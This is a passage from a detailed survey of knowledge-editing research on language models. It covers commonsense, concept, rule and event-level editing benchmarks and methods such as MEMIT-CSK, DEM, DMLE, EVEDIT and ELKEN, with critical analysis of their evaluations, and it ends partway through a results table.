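Gupta and colleagues also ran causal tracing, adding noise to the subject, the verb or the object in turn. The untuned model showed no clear pattern. In the tuned model, restoring early layers at the last token of the corrupted word had a strong effect. They had expected good performance to matter here, since a model that is guessing has little accuracy for noise to destroy and so little for a restored state to recover. But fine-tuning may instead have created the pathway that tracing then found, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If fine-tuning did create the pathway, the result shows how the tuned model produces a label but is weaker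 evidence of where the original model held its commonsense knowledge.

The third step is to choose a token and a window of layers. MEMIT takes the layer with the strongest tracing effect and the four layers before it. MEMIT-CSK also considers the window with the highest average effect. Suppose the effects at layers 1 to 9 are

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1

The strongest layer is layer 5, so MEMIT would edit layers 1 to 5, where the average effect is 0.28. Layers 4 to 8 have an average of 0.44, so MEMIT-CSK would try those as well. It also tries neighbouring windows, windows of three layers, all three words and different learning rates. Tracing is therefore used only to suggest candidate layers, and MEMIT-CSK keeps the combination that scores best on the validation statements.

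For PEP3k, editing at the last token of the verb in layers 6 to 8 worked best. It reached an F1 score of 95.09 on the validation statements, compared with 90.51 for ordinary MEMIT, which edits at the subject. (F1 combines precision and recall and is almost the same as accuracy here.) For 20Q, editing at the subject gave the best validation score, 92.31 compared with 90.32 for ordinary MEMIT. This smaller improvement came from a better choice of layers and learning rate.

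Finally, the method applies MEMIT's update to the statements that the model misjudged. The keys come from the chosen word, and the values make the right label more likely.

### What the edits fixed and what they broke

The main test used a separate edit set of 1,531 PEP3k statements, with the settings carried over from the validation statements. The editor received the right label for every statement the model got wrong, so a high score means the corrections worked and did little damage to the model's other judgements in the set. The score doesn't measure accuracy on new statements.

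Gupta and colleagues compared the edits with two versions of fine-tuning on the same mistakes. The first ran for a fixed number of epochs (passes over the data), chosen using the validation statements. The second used the checkpoint that scored best on the edit set itself, an advantage the edits did not have.

| Method | F1 on the PEP3k edit set | Mistakes corrected | Correct judgements broken |
|---|---|---|---|
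| No correction | 76.47 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning, fixed epochs | 56.89 | 98.89% | 55.25% |
| Fine-tuning, early stopping | 80.93 | 50.83% | 9.82% |
| Edit at the subject | 84.72 | 77.22% | 12.98% |
| Edit at the verb | 91.90 | 88.33% | 7.00% |
| Edit at the object | 86.69 | 72.78% | 8.97% |

The verb edit corrected about 318 of 360 mistakes and introduced about 82 errors among the 1,171 judgements that had been right. Fine-tuning with early stopping corrected about 183 mistakes and introduced about 115 errors.

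The best word to edit depended on the dataset. On the 20Q edit set, editing the object raised the model's score from 75.77 to 88.09, compared with 86.46 for the subject and 79.03 for the verb. GPT-2 Large also did best with verb edits on PEP3k and object edits on 20Q. Someone with a new collection of commonsense errors would have to search again for the best place to edit.

The researchers also repeated causal tracing on statements that the models had previously misjudged and now judged correctly. When they corrupted the verb, restoring its last token had an average effect of 0.468 in the verb-edited model, compared with 0.200 in the model fine-tuned with early stopping. They take this as confirmation that the judgement is localised where they made the edit. This is weak evidence, because writing the right label into the verb's representation should make that representation more important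 regardless of where the knowledge was before.

### Do related judgements change too?

If a model learns that soil absorbs oil, it should also accept that dirt soaks up oil. To test this, Gupta and colleagues built a probe set around the statements that both GPT-2 models had misjudged, 265 from PEP3k and 381 from 20Q. GPT-3 wrote the variations, and the researchers cleaned them by hand. For "Soil absorbs oil", the probe set includes:

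- synonyms that should get the same label, such as "Dirt absorbs oil" and "Soil absorbs grease"
- paraphrases, such as "Land absorbs oil"
- two statements that explain the label, one of which is that soil is porous and can therefore absorb oil
- neighbours whose label should stay as it was, such as "Soil absorbs fire"

The table gives the results for PEP3k. The first column of scores averages over synonyms, paraphrases and reasoning statements, and the last gives the scores for reasoning statements alone.

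| Method | Affected statements judged correctly | Unaffected judgements that stayed the same | Reasoning statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.51% | 100% | 31.13% |
| Fine-tuning, fixed epochs | 77.75% | 25.89% | 62.26% |
| Fine-tuning, early stopping | 41.22% | 77.09% | 55.66% |
| Edit at the subject | 45.40% | 72.68% | 35.85% |
| Edit at the verb | 46.28% | 58.15% | 31.13% |
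| Edit at the object | 43.69% | 57.96% | 34.72% |

The verb edit, which did best on the edit set, did not change accuracy on the reasoning statements, and accuracy on paraphrases rose only from 33.64% to 37.41%. It also changed more than 40% of the judgements that should have stayed the same. Gupta and colleagues describe the edits as balanced and conclude that MEMIT-CSK generalises semantically. That seems generous for PEP3k, because the gains there came mostly from synonyms.

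Fine-tuning for a fixed number of epochs scored much higher on the affected statements, but it kept only a quarter of the judgements that should have stayed the same. Its score on the reasoning statements should also be read with some caution, because all of those statements are true and a model can score higher just by answering True more often.

The way keys work partly explains the verb edit's results. Words after the verb don't affect its key, so "Soil absorbs oil" and "Soil absorbs grease" share one, and the edit applies in full to both. After the verb edit, the model judged 71.05% of the statements with a synonymous object correctly. But "Soil absorbs fire" also has the same key, and when the object changed to something different, only 57.06% of judgements stayed the same. Replacing the verb with a synonym changes the key, and the model judged only 34.47% of those statements correctly.

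The case for editing is stronger on 20Q. The object edit raised accuracy on affected statements from 32.05% to 49.16% and preserved 84.25% of the unaffected judgements. Fine-tuning with early stopping preserved slightly more of these judgements (86.95%) but raised accuracy on affected statements to only 36.32%. Reasoning scores changed little under any method. The object edit did best, raising the score from 39.38% to 41.90%.

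Some of the labels are debatable. 20Q marks "Furnishings make noise" as implausible even though chairs can creak, so a model must reject the paraphrase "Furniture can be a source of noise" to be correct on the probe set.

### Commonsense in free text

People usually want a model to explain or predict something in a sentence, not just label a statement True or False. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this, CKEBench, with 15,600 samples from ATOMIC, a database of everyday events with their causes and effects. One prompt describes a person about to get married and asks what that person wants as a result. The target answer is "live happily ever after".

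The longer target brings back the problem with "People eat". Someone about to get married might equally want to book a honeymoon, but CKEBench would compare that answer with its only target.

Ordinary causal tracing measures the probability of a short answer, which doesn't suit a target that averages 16 tokens. Huang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B to rate how similar the model's output was to the target after each restoration, and averaged the two ratings. They also replaced "PersonX" with various names and kept only the locations that appeared every time, to separate general knowledge from facts about a particular name.

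Across 2,300 samples, the feed-forward locations were mostly in the early and middle layers, while the attention locations were scattered over most of the model. The researchers conclude that commonsense knowledge is dispersed and that editing the same few layers for every sample is a mistake.

Their dynamics-aware editing method (DEM) therefore chooses layers separately for each sample. It runs the prompt through the model and measures the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden state before and after each layer. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. DEM selects the three layers with similarity closest to zero, on the assumption that they change the vector most. It then updates both the feed-forward and the attention weights in those layers, using a formula taken from MEMIT.

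The evidence for this selection rule is hard to assess. In a separate experiment on how the model recalls knowledge, the paper first takes a similarity near zero to mean that a layer contributes a lot, and later that it contributes little.

The results for GPT-J are below. PMET is a relative of MEMIT that edits fixed layers. The scores are GPT-4's similarity ratings, so a score of 60.3 does not mean that 60.3% of the edits succeeded.

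| Editor | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | "Commonsense" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 12.1 | 7.2 |
| MEMIT | 45.6 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| PMET | 56.8 | 53.3 | 27.9 |
| DEM | 60.3 | 57.4 | 41.7 |

DEM's largest advantage is on the "commonsense" score, which seems to test the same event with a different person in it. DEM also varies people's names while it searches for the new values, so it is partly optimized for this test. The pattern was similar on Llama 2 7B, where DEM had a commonsense score of 43.4 and PMET had 27.7.

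Huang and colleagues then removed one part of DEM at a time. When they stopped choosing layers for each sample, the commonsense score fell from 41.7 to 31.5, while the score on the edited prompt fell only from 60.3 to 57.6. Without the feed-forward edits, the score on the edited prompt dropped to 18.8. Without the attention edits, DEM still scored 58.5 on the edited prompt and 40.1 on commonsense. The researchers call attention layers crucial, and their tracing found knowledge there, but editing those layers seems to add little in these tests. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found a similar gap between tracing and editing for facts.

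### Adding abstract versions of a statement

MEMIT-CSK and DEM rely on the model to generalize a correction to similar cases. *CONKE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a pipeline called ConKE that instead writes out those cases and edits them too.

The pipeline starts by finding mistakes automatically. It gives a model an event from AbstractATOMIC, a relative of ATOMIC that includes more abstract events, and prompts the model to add a relation and a consequence. VERA, a separate model trained to rate commonsense statements, scores the result between 0 and 1. The pipeline treats anything below 0.5 as implausible and passes it on for editing.

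GPT-4o then rewrites each piece of knowledge in more general terms and produces new examples of it. A statement that coffee in the evening keeps people awake might become one about stimulating drinks, and then one about strong tea. This does not change the definition of "stimulating drink". The process produced about 160,000 triples, which the researchers used with MEMIT, ROME or GRACE to edit four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-J.

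On events from the test set, the edited models produced a larger share of statements that VERA rated plausible, and MEMIT and GRACE did better than ROME. The best edited model also improved on five commonsense question-answering benchmarks, with the largest gains on one about explaining observations and one about social situations. MEMIT edits led to higher VERA scores when they included the abstract versions and new examples.

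This last comparison is the most relevant to generalisation, but the version with abstraction also contains more statements, so part of its advantage could come from quantity. Making the same number of edits with unrelated statements or plain paraphrases would help to separate the effect of abstraction from that of quantity.

The study also uses VERA both to choose what to edit and to score the results, so an edited model could score better partly by producing the kind of statement VERA rates highly. Two experts saw the same trend in a sample of 200 outputs, but they mostly checked statements that VERA had already accepted, so their check provides little evidence about good statements that VERA rejected. The benchmark results are better evidence because they don't depend on VERA. Zhang and colleagues don't report locality, and they warn that repeated edits may eventually conflict.

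### Exceptions that hold in one household

In *CaseEdit*, Reddy and Kuo (2025) tried to teach models commonsense that is true only for a particular user. They used GPT-4o mini to generate 900 edits about household objects. One edit puts a butter knife in the garage toolbox, where its use changes from spreading to tightening screws. The test is multiple choice, with the old answer, the new answer and three distractors.

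After 50 edits in a row, AlphaEdit scored 0.93 for reliability, 0.91 for generalisation, 0.87 for locality and 0.90 for portability. It did better than ordinary MEMIT, which scored between 0.85 and 0.90. MEMIT-CSK, which is designed for commonsense, scored between 0.81 and 0.87. But Reddy and Kuo ran it on GPT-2 XL and the other methods on a newer Llama 3 model, so we can't tell from these scores whether its design gives it an advantage.

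The scores are also difficult to interpret. The unedited model gets 0.00 on every measure, including locality, although without edits it can't have lost any unrelated knowledge. The edited models were not very confident. With five options, guessing gives each a probability of 0.20. A single AlphaEdit edit raised the average probability of the new answer from 0.14 to 0.37, but after 100 edits it fell to 0.29. With MEMIT, it fell from 0.40 after one edit to 0.22 after 100.

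CaseEdit also counts the old answer to "What do I use my butter knife for?" as a failure. But a household that keeps one butter knife in the toolbox probably still spreads butter with another, so the old answer remains correct. A better edit request would include the location as a condition, and the evaluation would test the knife's use in both the garage and the kitchen.

Reddy and Kuo leave open how model size affects such edits and whether models trained for reasoning respond differently. Size alone may not make the edits work, since *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that direct weight edits to Llama 3.3 70B did not reliably implant even false factual claims in a way that generalised.

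## Changing a concept or a rule so that its instances follow

Correcting statements one at a time is slow when many of them follow from the same definition or rule. If a tax office changes its definition of a small business, thousands of firms change category. Ideally, editing the definition once in a language model would also change the model's answers about those firms.

### Giving a concept a new definition

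In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested this with ConceptEdit, a benchmark of 452 concepts and 8,767 instances from the DBpedia database. Each edit keeps a concept's name but gives it the definition of another concept. For the prompt "The definition of publisher is", the target might change from a company that prints and distributes media to "very tall building". Every concept has two possible replacements, one from the same broad category and one from a different one. For example, "military person" can be redefined as someone who rides in horse races or as a place where people live.

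The definitions average 13 tokens, which makes reliability harder to interpret. ConceptEdit scores the target token by token, so a model can predict most of the tokens correctly and still generate a different text, because one early wrong token affects everything after it. After one edit meant to replace the definition of a kind of prison camp with that of a kind of minor planet, the model described a film from 1945.

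Wang and colleagues therefore added two measures. For Concept Consistency, GPT-4 reads the definition that the edited model writes and gives it 1 if it is close to the new definition, −1 if it is close to the old one, and 0 if it is close to neither. For Instance Change, the model answers a yes-or-no question before and after the edit, such as whether Victoria University Press belongs to the category "publisher". Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the score for each instance is

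Instance Change = answer before − answer after

If "publisher" now means a very tall building, the answer should go from yes to no, which scores 1.

Instance Change checks only whether old instances leave the category. An edited model should also accept the Empire State Building as a publisher, but this isn't tested. A damaged model that answered no to every question would therefore score very well.

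### New definitions, old instances

The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B Chat when the new definition came from the same broad category. The method in the last row is a form of in-context editing.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 89.6% | 84.5% | 0.7% |
| ROME | 92.5% | 70.9% | 92.8% | 32.7% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 78.5% | 89.9% | 30.8% |
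| Definition in the prompt | 89.2% | 87.4% | 76.9% | 3.8% |

Fine-tuning was best at producing the new definition but had almost no effect on the instances. It also scored highest on Concept Consistency, where GPT-4 rated 366 of the model's definitions as closer to the new meaning and 71 as closer to the old one. So a model can state the new definition of a publisher and still classify a university press as a publisher.

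ROME and MEMIT changed about a third of the instances on this model, but neither changed more than 17% on Mistral 7B. On GPT-J, putting the definition in the prompt gave a score of −18%, meaning more answers went from no to yes than from yes to no. Wang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-J not recognising some of the instances before the edit.

One likely reason for the low scores is that the model can answer the question without the definition. It was trained on many texts that associate university presses with publishing, and the word "Press" is a strong clue by itself. Changing how the model completes "The definition of publisher is" leaves those associations in place.

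Wang and colleagues also used causal tracing to look for an explanation. For definitions, both feed-forward and attention blocks mattered at the concept's tokens. For instances, feed-forward blocks mattered at the instance's name, and attention blocks mattered towards the end of the prompt. They suggest this difference could explain why weight edits change definitions more easily than instances. But they show traces for only two concepts, "publisher" and "school", and do not test whether edits at the places they found would change more instances.

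A later benchmark, *RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), supports this finding. It tested whether edited models could reason about related concepts as well as instances, and found that existing methods struggled.

### Making many concept edits in a row

The ConceptEdit experiments reset the model after every edit. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead used ROME to make the edits one after another on Llama 2 7B and tested them all at the end.

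| Number of edits | Reliability | Locality | Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.2% | 35.7% | 25% |
| 50 | 55.4% | 19.9% | 12% |
| 100 | 28.3% | 5.7% | 10% |
| 200 | 10.1% | 5.3% | −9% |

The model's general abilities collapsed too. Its score on mathematical reasoning was 75.1 after 20 edits, 12.3 after 100 and zero after 200. Ma and colleagues report that both the edits and the general abilities deteriorated faster than with edits to facts, where ROME still did fairly well after 100 edits.

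They conclude that concepts are harder to edit than facts because they are more abstract. But length may also be part of the explanation, because ConceptEdit's targets are longer than the answers in zsRE. Each edit therefore has to make more tokens likely, and there are more tokens to get wrong. A comparison with equally long factual targets would help separate the effect of length from that of abstraction. The experiment also covers only one editing method and one model.

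Ma and colleagues' remedy, PRUNE, limits the accumulated weight change. It adds up all the updates and calculates the singular values of the total, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. If a singular value s is larger than the largest one in the original matrix, m, PRUNE replaces it with

m + log_α(s) − log_α(m)

Here α controls how strongly the method shrinks the value. The logarithm keeps a very large value only slightly above m.

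With PRUNE, reliability after 200 edits was 35.8% and locality was 46.7%. The reasoning score was 72.9 instead of zero, so PRUNE protected the model's general abilities much better than it protected the new definitions. Instance Change varied between 8% and 32% with no clear trend.

### One rule in three forms

A rule is harder to specify than a definition because people state it in words, write it as a formula and apply it to particular numbers. The benchmark RuleEdit (Jizhi Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 80 geometry-related rules, each with a formula, a description and a numerical instance. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, by a separate team (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), extends it to RuleEdit-200, which has 200 rules from mathematics and physics.

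As in CounterFact, the new targets are deliberately false. For example, the geometric mean of a and b is √(ab), so for 16 and 9 it is √144 = 12. The edit changes the rule to √(a + b), so the answer should become √25 = 5. The edit request contains all three forms.

| Form | Prompt, slightly shortened | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | "The geometric mean of two numbers a and b is calculated by" | G = √(a + b) |
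| Description | "The geometric mean of two numbers can be described as" | taking the square root of the sum of the numbers |
| Instance | "Given the numbers 16 and 9, their geometric mean can be calculated by" | G = √(16 + 9) = 5 |

RuleEdit-200 uses the three usual measures plus two for rules. Rule understanding measures whether the edited model gives the new rule consistently across its forms, and instance portability measures whether the model applies the rule correctly to numbers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores the edited model's free-text answers.

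The benchmark includes only rules that fit into a one-line formula and leaves out those with many conditions. Its results may therefore not apply to legal or company rules, where the conditions and exceptions are often the difficult part.

### Separate layers for formulas and instances

Wang and colleagues ran causal tracing on the three forms separately, using the original rules and adding noise to the rule's name. In GPT-J, the effects at the last token of the name peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions, and in layers 13 to 15 for instances. The effects also peaked earlier for formulas and descriptions than for instances in three newer models, although the gap was smaller in Llama 3 8B, where the peaks were in layers 7 to 9 and 15 to 16.

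The researchers conclude that different parts of the network support different forms of a rule. They link the early layers to concepts and symbols, and the middle layers to computation.

The link to computation is doubtful, at least for prompts like their example, "The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is". The last token of the name is "mean", which comes before the numbers, so its hidden state can't contain a result calculated from them. The middle-layer peak might instead show when information about the rule becomes useful to later tokens.

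It is also unclear how well the models had learned the rules. Before its edit, GPT-J completed the formula prompt for the geometric mean with a × b, without the square root. Tracing used 200 distinct samples for each form, copied five times to make 1,000. The copies may average out some of the random noise, but they don't add evidence from new rules.

The editing method that follows from the tracing is called Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE). It builds on MEMIT but edits two separate groups of layers instead of one. Formulas and descriptions share one update in the early layers, which solves

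ΔW_fd = argmin over M of [ Σ ‖M k_f − v_f‖² + Σ ‖M k_d − v_d‖² ]

Instances have their own update in the middle layers, which solves

ΔW_i = argmin over M of Σ ‖M k_i − v_i‖²

The subscripts f, d and i on the keys and values stand for formula, description and instance, and each sum runs over the edits of one form. M is the weight change, so each value v must be the change that the edit should make to the layer's output. The formulas leave out MEMIT's term for protecting old associations, although the researchers' implementation follows MEMIT's protocol.

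In the shared update for the geometric mean, the formula and description prompts both begin with "The geometric mean", so they produce exactly the same key at "mean". If their values, v_f and v_d, differ, no matrix can return both. The solution with the smallest total error returns their average, (v_f + v_d)/2, and the rest of the prompt has to determine whether the model writes a formula or a description. The instance prompt mentions 16 and 9 before the name, so its key is different.

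### How much of the improvement comes from the layers?

On Qwen2-7B, DMLE scored 87.63% for rule understanding, compared with 19.63% for MEMIT. But the two methods differed in more than the choice of layers. Wang and colleagues gave the same model all three forms of a rule with DMLE, whereas with MEMIT they edited each form separately and averaged the results, so a model that had received only the formula also had to produce the description.

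Their ablation changes one part of the method at a time, which helps separate these effects. The table also includes ordinary MEMIT from their main experiment.

| What the model received, Qwen2-7B | Layers edited | Rule understanding | Instance portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One form (MEMIT) | One fixed range | 19.63% | 39.92% |
| All three forms, separate updates | One fixed range | 82.50% | 50.58% |
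| All three forms, separate updates | Early and middle | 84.88% | 63.92% |
| All three forms, shared update for formula and description (DMLE) | Early and middle | 87.63% | 64.58% |

Supplying all three forms accounts for 62.87 of the 68.00 points gained in rule understanding, or about 92%. Using different layers adds 2.38 points, and sharing an update between the formula and the description adds 2.75. In instance portability, supplying all three forms accounts for 10.66 of the 24.66 points gained, or about 43%. Using different layers adds 13.34 points, and the shared update adds 0.66.

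The pattern is similar for rule understanding on Llama 3 8B, where supplying all the forms accounts for 29.87 of the 33.50 points gained. For instance portability, supplying all the forms accounts for 8.92 of the 14.63 points gained, and using different layers accounts for 4.92. DMLE's reliability on this model was 54.16%, so nearly half of the direct edits failed.

Wang and colleagues say ordinary editors are weak because they change only a single layer or a small block of layers. Their ablation doesn't support this explanation for rule understanding, since changing a small block worked nearly as well as DMLE once the model had received all three forms. The test may also favour models that have received every form. In the geometric-mean example, the prompt that tests the rule is identical to the description prompt used in the edit, so a model edited with the description needs only reliability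 to pass, meaning it has to reproduce the answer it was edited to give.

The choice of layers matters more for instance portability, but the reason is uncertain. Instances may work better in the middle layers because of how the model uses rules, as the researchers argue. Alternatively, any second group of layers might help, because the instance update would interfere less with the others. Swapping the two groups, or choosing them at random, would distinguish between these explanations, but the ablation includes neither test. The omission is important because *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that tracing was a poor guide to where factual edits succeed.

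Putting one form of the rule in the prompt gave an instance portability of 50.58% on Qwen2-7B, the same as editing all three forms into one fixed range of layers.

### Did the model learn the rule?

In the geometric-mean example, the edit uses 16 and 9, and the test uses new numbers, 12 and 13. Both pairs add up to 25, so the correct answer is 5 in both cases. A model that had only learned to output "5" when asked for a geometric mean would therefore pass.

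GPT-J's answer after the edit suggests that it had learned more than this. It wrote √(12 + 13), then √25, then 5, so it put the new numbers into the new formula and added them correctly. In another example, the researchers changed the law of refraction from n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂ to n₁ − sin θ₁ = n₂ − sin θ₂. Given n₁ = 1.5, sin θ₁ = 0.5 and n₂ = 1.2, the edited model correctly answered 0.2. But when they asked for the formula in slightly different words, it gave a wrong one.

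Two correct calculations are encouraging but too few to show how often the model applies a rule to new numbers. A better test for the geometric mean would use numbers with a different answer, such as 20 and 16, which should give 6. It would also help to know how many of the benchmark's test instances share an answer with the instance used in the edit.

Even a perfect score on new numbers would not show that instances follow from the rule, because DMLE's edit includes a worked instance. The model might be copying the pattern of √(16 + 9) = 5 without using the formula or the description. Ruling this out would require editing only the formula and the description, then testing the model on numbers. MEMIT's 39.92% doesn't show it either, because it averages over models that each received a single form, including some that received the instance.

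The edit also affected a neighbouring rule. After learning the new geometric mean, GPT-J wrote about the geometric mean when prompted for the formula of the arithmetic mean. Across the benchmark, DMLE's locality was between 34% and 52%, depending on the model, which was slightly better than MEMIT's but still low for a method meant to change one rule.

### Editing the rule without its instances

An earlier benchmark, also called *RuleEdit* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025), does leave the instances out of the edit. It edits legal, medical and historical rules, then tests cases that follow from them. One rule sets a six-month suspension and a $1,000 fine for drivers whose breath alcohol is between 0.20% and 0.80%. The test asks about a driver at 0.56%, who should receive the same penalty.

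Zhou and colleagues argue that ConceptEdit's questions about category membership can't test effects like this. They also introduce a method, Rule-Transfer Editing (RTE), which leaves the model's weights unchanged. One network compresses each new rule into a set of vectors and stores them. When a question arrives, a second network combines the stored vectors according to their relevance and inserts the result into the model's attention blocks.

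RTE trains both networks in advance on other rules, with the loss

L = L_rule + c_g L_reworded + c_p L_instance

The constants c_g and c_p set the weights of rewordings and instances. The networks therefore learn a general way to get from a rule to its instances, but they don't receive the instances of the test rules.

The table shows F1 scores for Llama 2 7B after 100 edits from all three fields. F1 measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one, so a partly correct answer gets partial credit.

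| Method | The edited rule | Reworded rule | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 6.1 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| LoRA | 1.5 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| MEND | 11.7 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| GRACE | 94.0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| RTE | 44.7 | 40.7 | 44.3 |

GRACE, which stores edits outside the weights, recalled the edited rules almost perfectly but hardly ever applied them to instances. ROME failed at everything, probably because so many successive edits had damaged the model; after only ten edits, it scored 45.4 on instances. RTE had by far the best score on instances after 100 edits, but that score was 44.3, so many of its answers were wrong or incomplete. Its result is still better evidence than RuleEdit-200 provides that an edited rule carries over to its instances, because the edit contained no instance of the rule.

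The benchmark has no measure of locality, so it can't show whether the model applies a rule too widely. In the drink-driving example, the instance has the same answer as the rule. A model that answered every question about drunk drivers with a six-month suspension and a $1,000 fine would pass the test, which asks about a driver at 0.56%. A question about a driver at 0.10% would reveal the mistake.

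## Adding an event and its consequences

A single event can change many facts, most of which its description doesn't mention. *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Lionel Messi leaving the American club Inter Miami for Inter Milan. Editing a triple would change only his club, but a language model should change its answers to at least four questions after the event.

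| Question | Answer after the event | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Which club does Messi play for? | Inter Milan | The event itself |
| Which league does he play in? | Serie A | Knowing that Inter Milan plays in Serie A |
| Who is the captain of Inter Miami? | Unknown | Knowing that Messi was the captain |
| How will Inter Milan's ticket revenue change? | It will probably rise | Knowing that Messi attracts crowds |

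The question about the captain requires the model to drop an old answer without getting a new one, and the question about revenue has no certain answer.

### What stays fixed when something changes

To work out the consequences of an event, one has to assume that other facts stay the same. Messi's new league is Serie A only if Inter Milan still plays there. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, call the old facts that one holds fixed the deduction anchor. The editing boundary is everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. If A is the anchor, E the edit, and B(X) the set of all statements that follow from X, then

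editing boundary = B(A ∪ E)

The model should drop every old belief that the boundary contradicts. If K is the set of old beliefs, the beliefs to drop (D) and the new set of beliefs (K′) are

D = {p in K : "not p" is in B(A ∪ E)}

K′ = B((K without D) ∪ E)

Suppose an edit puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. If the anchor includes "Tokyo is in Japan", the tower is now in Japan, and the model should no longer place it in France. If the anchor instead includes "The Eiffel Tower is in France", Tokyo is now in France. The triple allows this second reading, even though it sounds absurd.

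Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work on editing implicitly used one of two anchors, and that neither works. One is an empty anchor, where only rewordings of the edit should change. The edit alone contradicts neither "Tokyo is in Japan" nor "The Eiffel Tower is in France", so the model keeps both, and together they contradict the edit. The other anchor contains every old fact that the edit doesn't directly contradict, including these two statements, so it leads to the same contradiction. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, and the researchers call this result a knowledge explosion.

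They prove that a consistent anchor always exists for edits of this kind. They construct it by going through the old facts in order and keeping each one that is compatible with the edit and the facts already kept. A different order can produce a different anchor, so logic alone doesn't determine whether the tower or the city has moved.

A real model doesn't start to believe everything when its beliefs conflict. Liu and colleagues count a statement as known if the model gives the right continuation a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is less than 0.5. Because two conflicting answers to the same prompt can't both pass that threshold, the researchers predicted that a bare counterfactual would leave the model uncertain between them.

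One test put a sentence of the form "A is located near to B" before the prompt "A is located in the country of", where A and B were cities in different countries. The probability of the model's most likely answer fell, and it seemed to fall more in models that reason better.

The experiment only partly supports the prediction. The counterfactual was in the prompt, so the result doesn't show how changing the weights affects certainty. Cities in different countries can also be close together, as Copenhagen and Malmö are, so the added sentence may not contradict anything. Some loss of confidence is also reasonable when a request leaves the answer open, as work on belief revision would suggest. The result is better evidence that a bare triple is ambiguous than that it damages the model.

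### Describing how the change came about

Liu and colleagues address this by editing with a description of an event. They used GPT-3.5 to remove CounterFact edits that could not come true in the future and to write an event for each remaining edit, producing 15,157 events. In one, the band Anaal Nathrakh, formed in Birmingham, moves to Philadelphia and takes up a new sound influenced by the local music scene.

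This description makes it clear, without listing either fact as an anchor, that the band still comes from Birmingham and that Philadelphia is still in America. But it also turns a counterfactual into a change over time, which is easier to reconcile with the model's existing knowledge. This probably accounts for some of the benefit, and makes the approach less useful for correcting something that was always false.

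The researchers then gave three unedited models either the original fact or the event description and asked related questions. They measured certainty by averaging the log-likelihoods of five sampled answers to each question. Certainty was significantly higher with the description, partly because the questions came from the descriptions, which often contain the answers. But it was still higher when the questions came from the triples alone. Neither test measures whether the answers were correct.

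The main evaluation uses 500 events and five questions about each, including one that the event's description doesn't answer. One event is about Toko Yasuda, a professional violinist until 2023 who discovers a passion for the piano in 2024 and plans a solo concert for 2025. The model should answer "2024" when asked when she discovered this passion, but "I don't know" when asked how many hours a day she practised.

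### Training on questions about the event

Their editing method, Self-Edit, has three steps.

1. The unedited model writes questions about the event.
2. It answers them with the description in its prompt, or says that it doesn't know.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to respond to each question by reciting the description and then giving the answer.

The method therefore works out some of the consequences before it changes the weights. But the quality of its training data depends on how accurately the model interprets the event. In the researchers' example, the model answered that Yasuda had played the violin professionally for ten years before she discovered the piano. The description doesn't say how long she had played, so the fine-tuning data contained an invented fact.

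The table shows how Llama 2 7B Chat scored when completing sentences about one event. An automatic evaluator rated the text from 0 to 1 on how consistent it was with the event and how natural it was. GPT-3.5 broke the event into triples for ROME, MEMIT, PMET and GRACE.

| Method | Consistency with the event | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.324 | 0.894 |
| ROME | 0.331 | 0.671 |
| MEMIT | 0.334 | 0.629 |
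| PMET | 0.346 | 0.840 |
| GRACE | 0.436 | 0.702 |
| Self-Edit | 0.512 | 0.804 |
| Event in the prompt | 0.726 | 0.903 |

ROME and MEMIT hardly improved consistency, and they made the text much less natural. When asked why Anaal Nathrakh had become popular, the model edited with ROME repeated "UK-based Birmingham" dozens of times. Self-Edit did better even though it had trained on 100 events at once.

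Putting the event in the prompt worked best for a single event, but Self-Edit did better with many. With 59 descriptions, the most that fitted into the Llama 2 prompt, prompting scored 0.426 for consistency and Self-Edit scored 0.502. With 100 events, Self-Edit scored 0.501, ordinary fine-tuning on the descriptions 0.340 and the unedited model 0.320. *EVEDIT* gives the improvement as 55.6% in its abstract and over 56.6% in its introduction. The second figure matches the relative increase from 0.320 to 0.501.

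Self-Edit was much less successful at learning which questions were unanswerable. In question answering, it recognised 32.0% of them, and only 29.6% of its "I don't know" answers were correct. One question in five was unanswerable, so random "I don't know" answers would have been correct about 20% of the time.

### Getting every answer right

Peng and colleagues built a larger benchmark, ELKEN, with 1,515 invented events, 6,449 questions about facts and 10,150 about tendencies, such as the likely change in ticket revenue. For the factual questions, they wrote templates for 16 types of event, such as "[Player A] transferred to [Club B]". Three annotators then identified which of 81 common relations each type of event would change. Other questions ask about properties of the same people and organisations that the event should not change.

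ELKEN measures reliability in two ways. Question-level reliability is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and edit-level reliability is the share of events for which it answers every question correctly. Edit-level reliability can be much lower. For example, if each event has four questions and the model has an independent 50% chance of answering each correctly, it will get all four right for only one event in 16 on average.

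| Model and method | Factual questions right | Events with every factual question right | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 2.3% | 0.0% | 67.2% |
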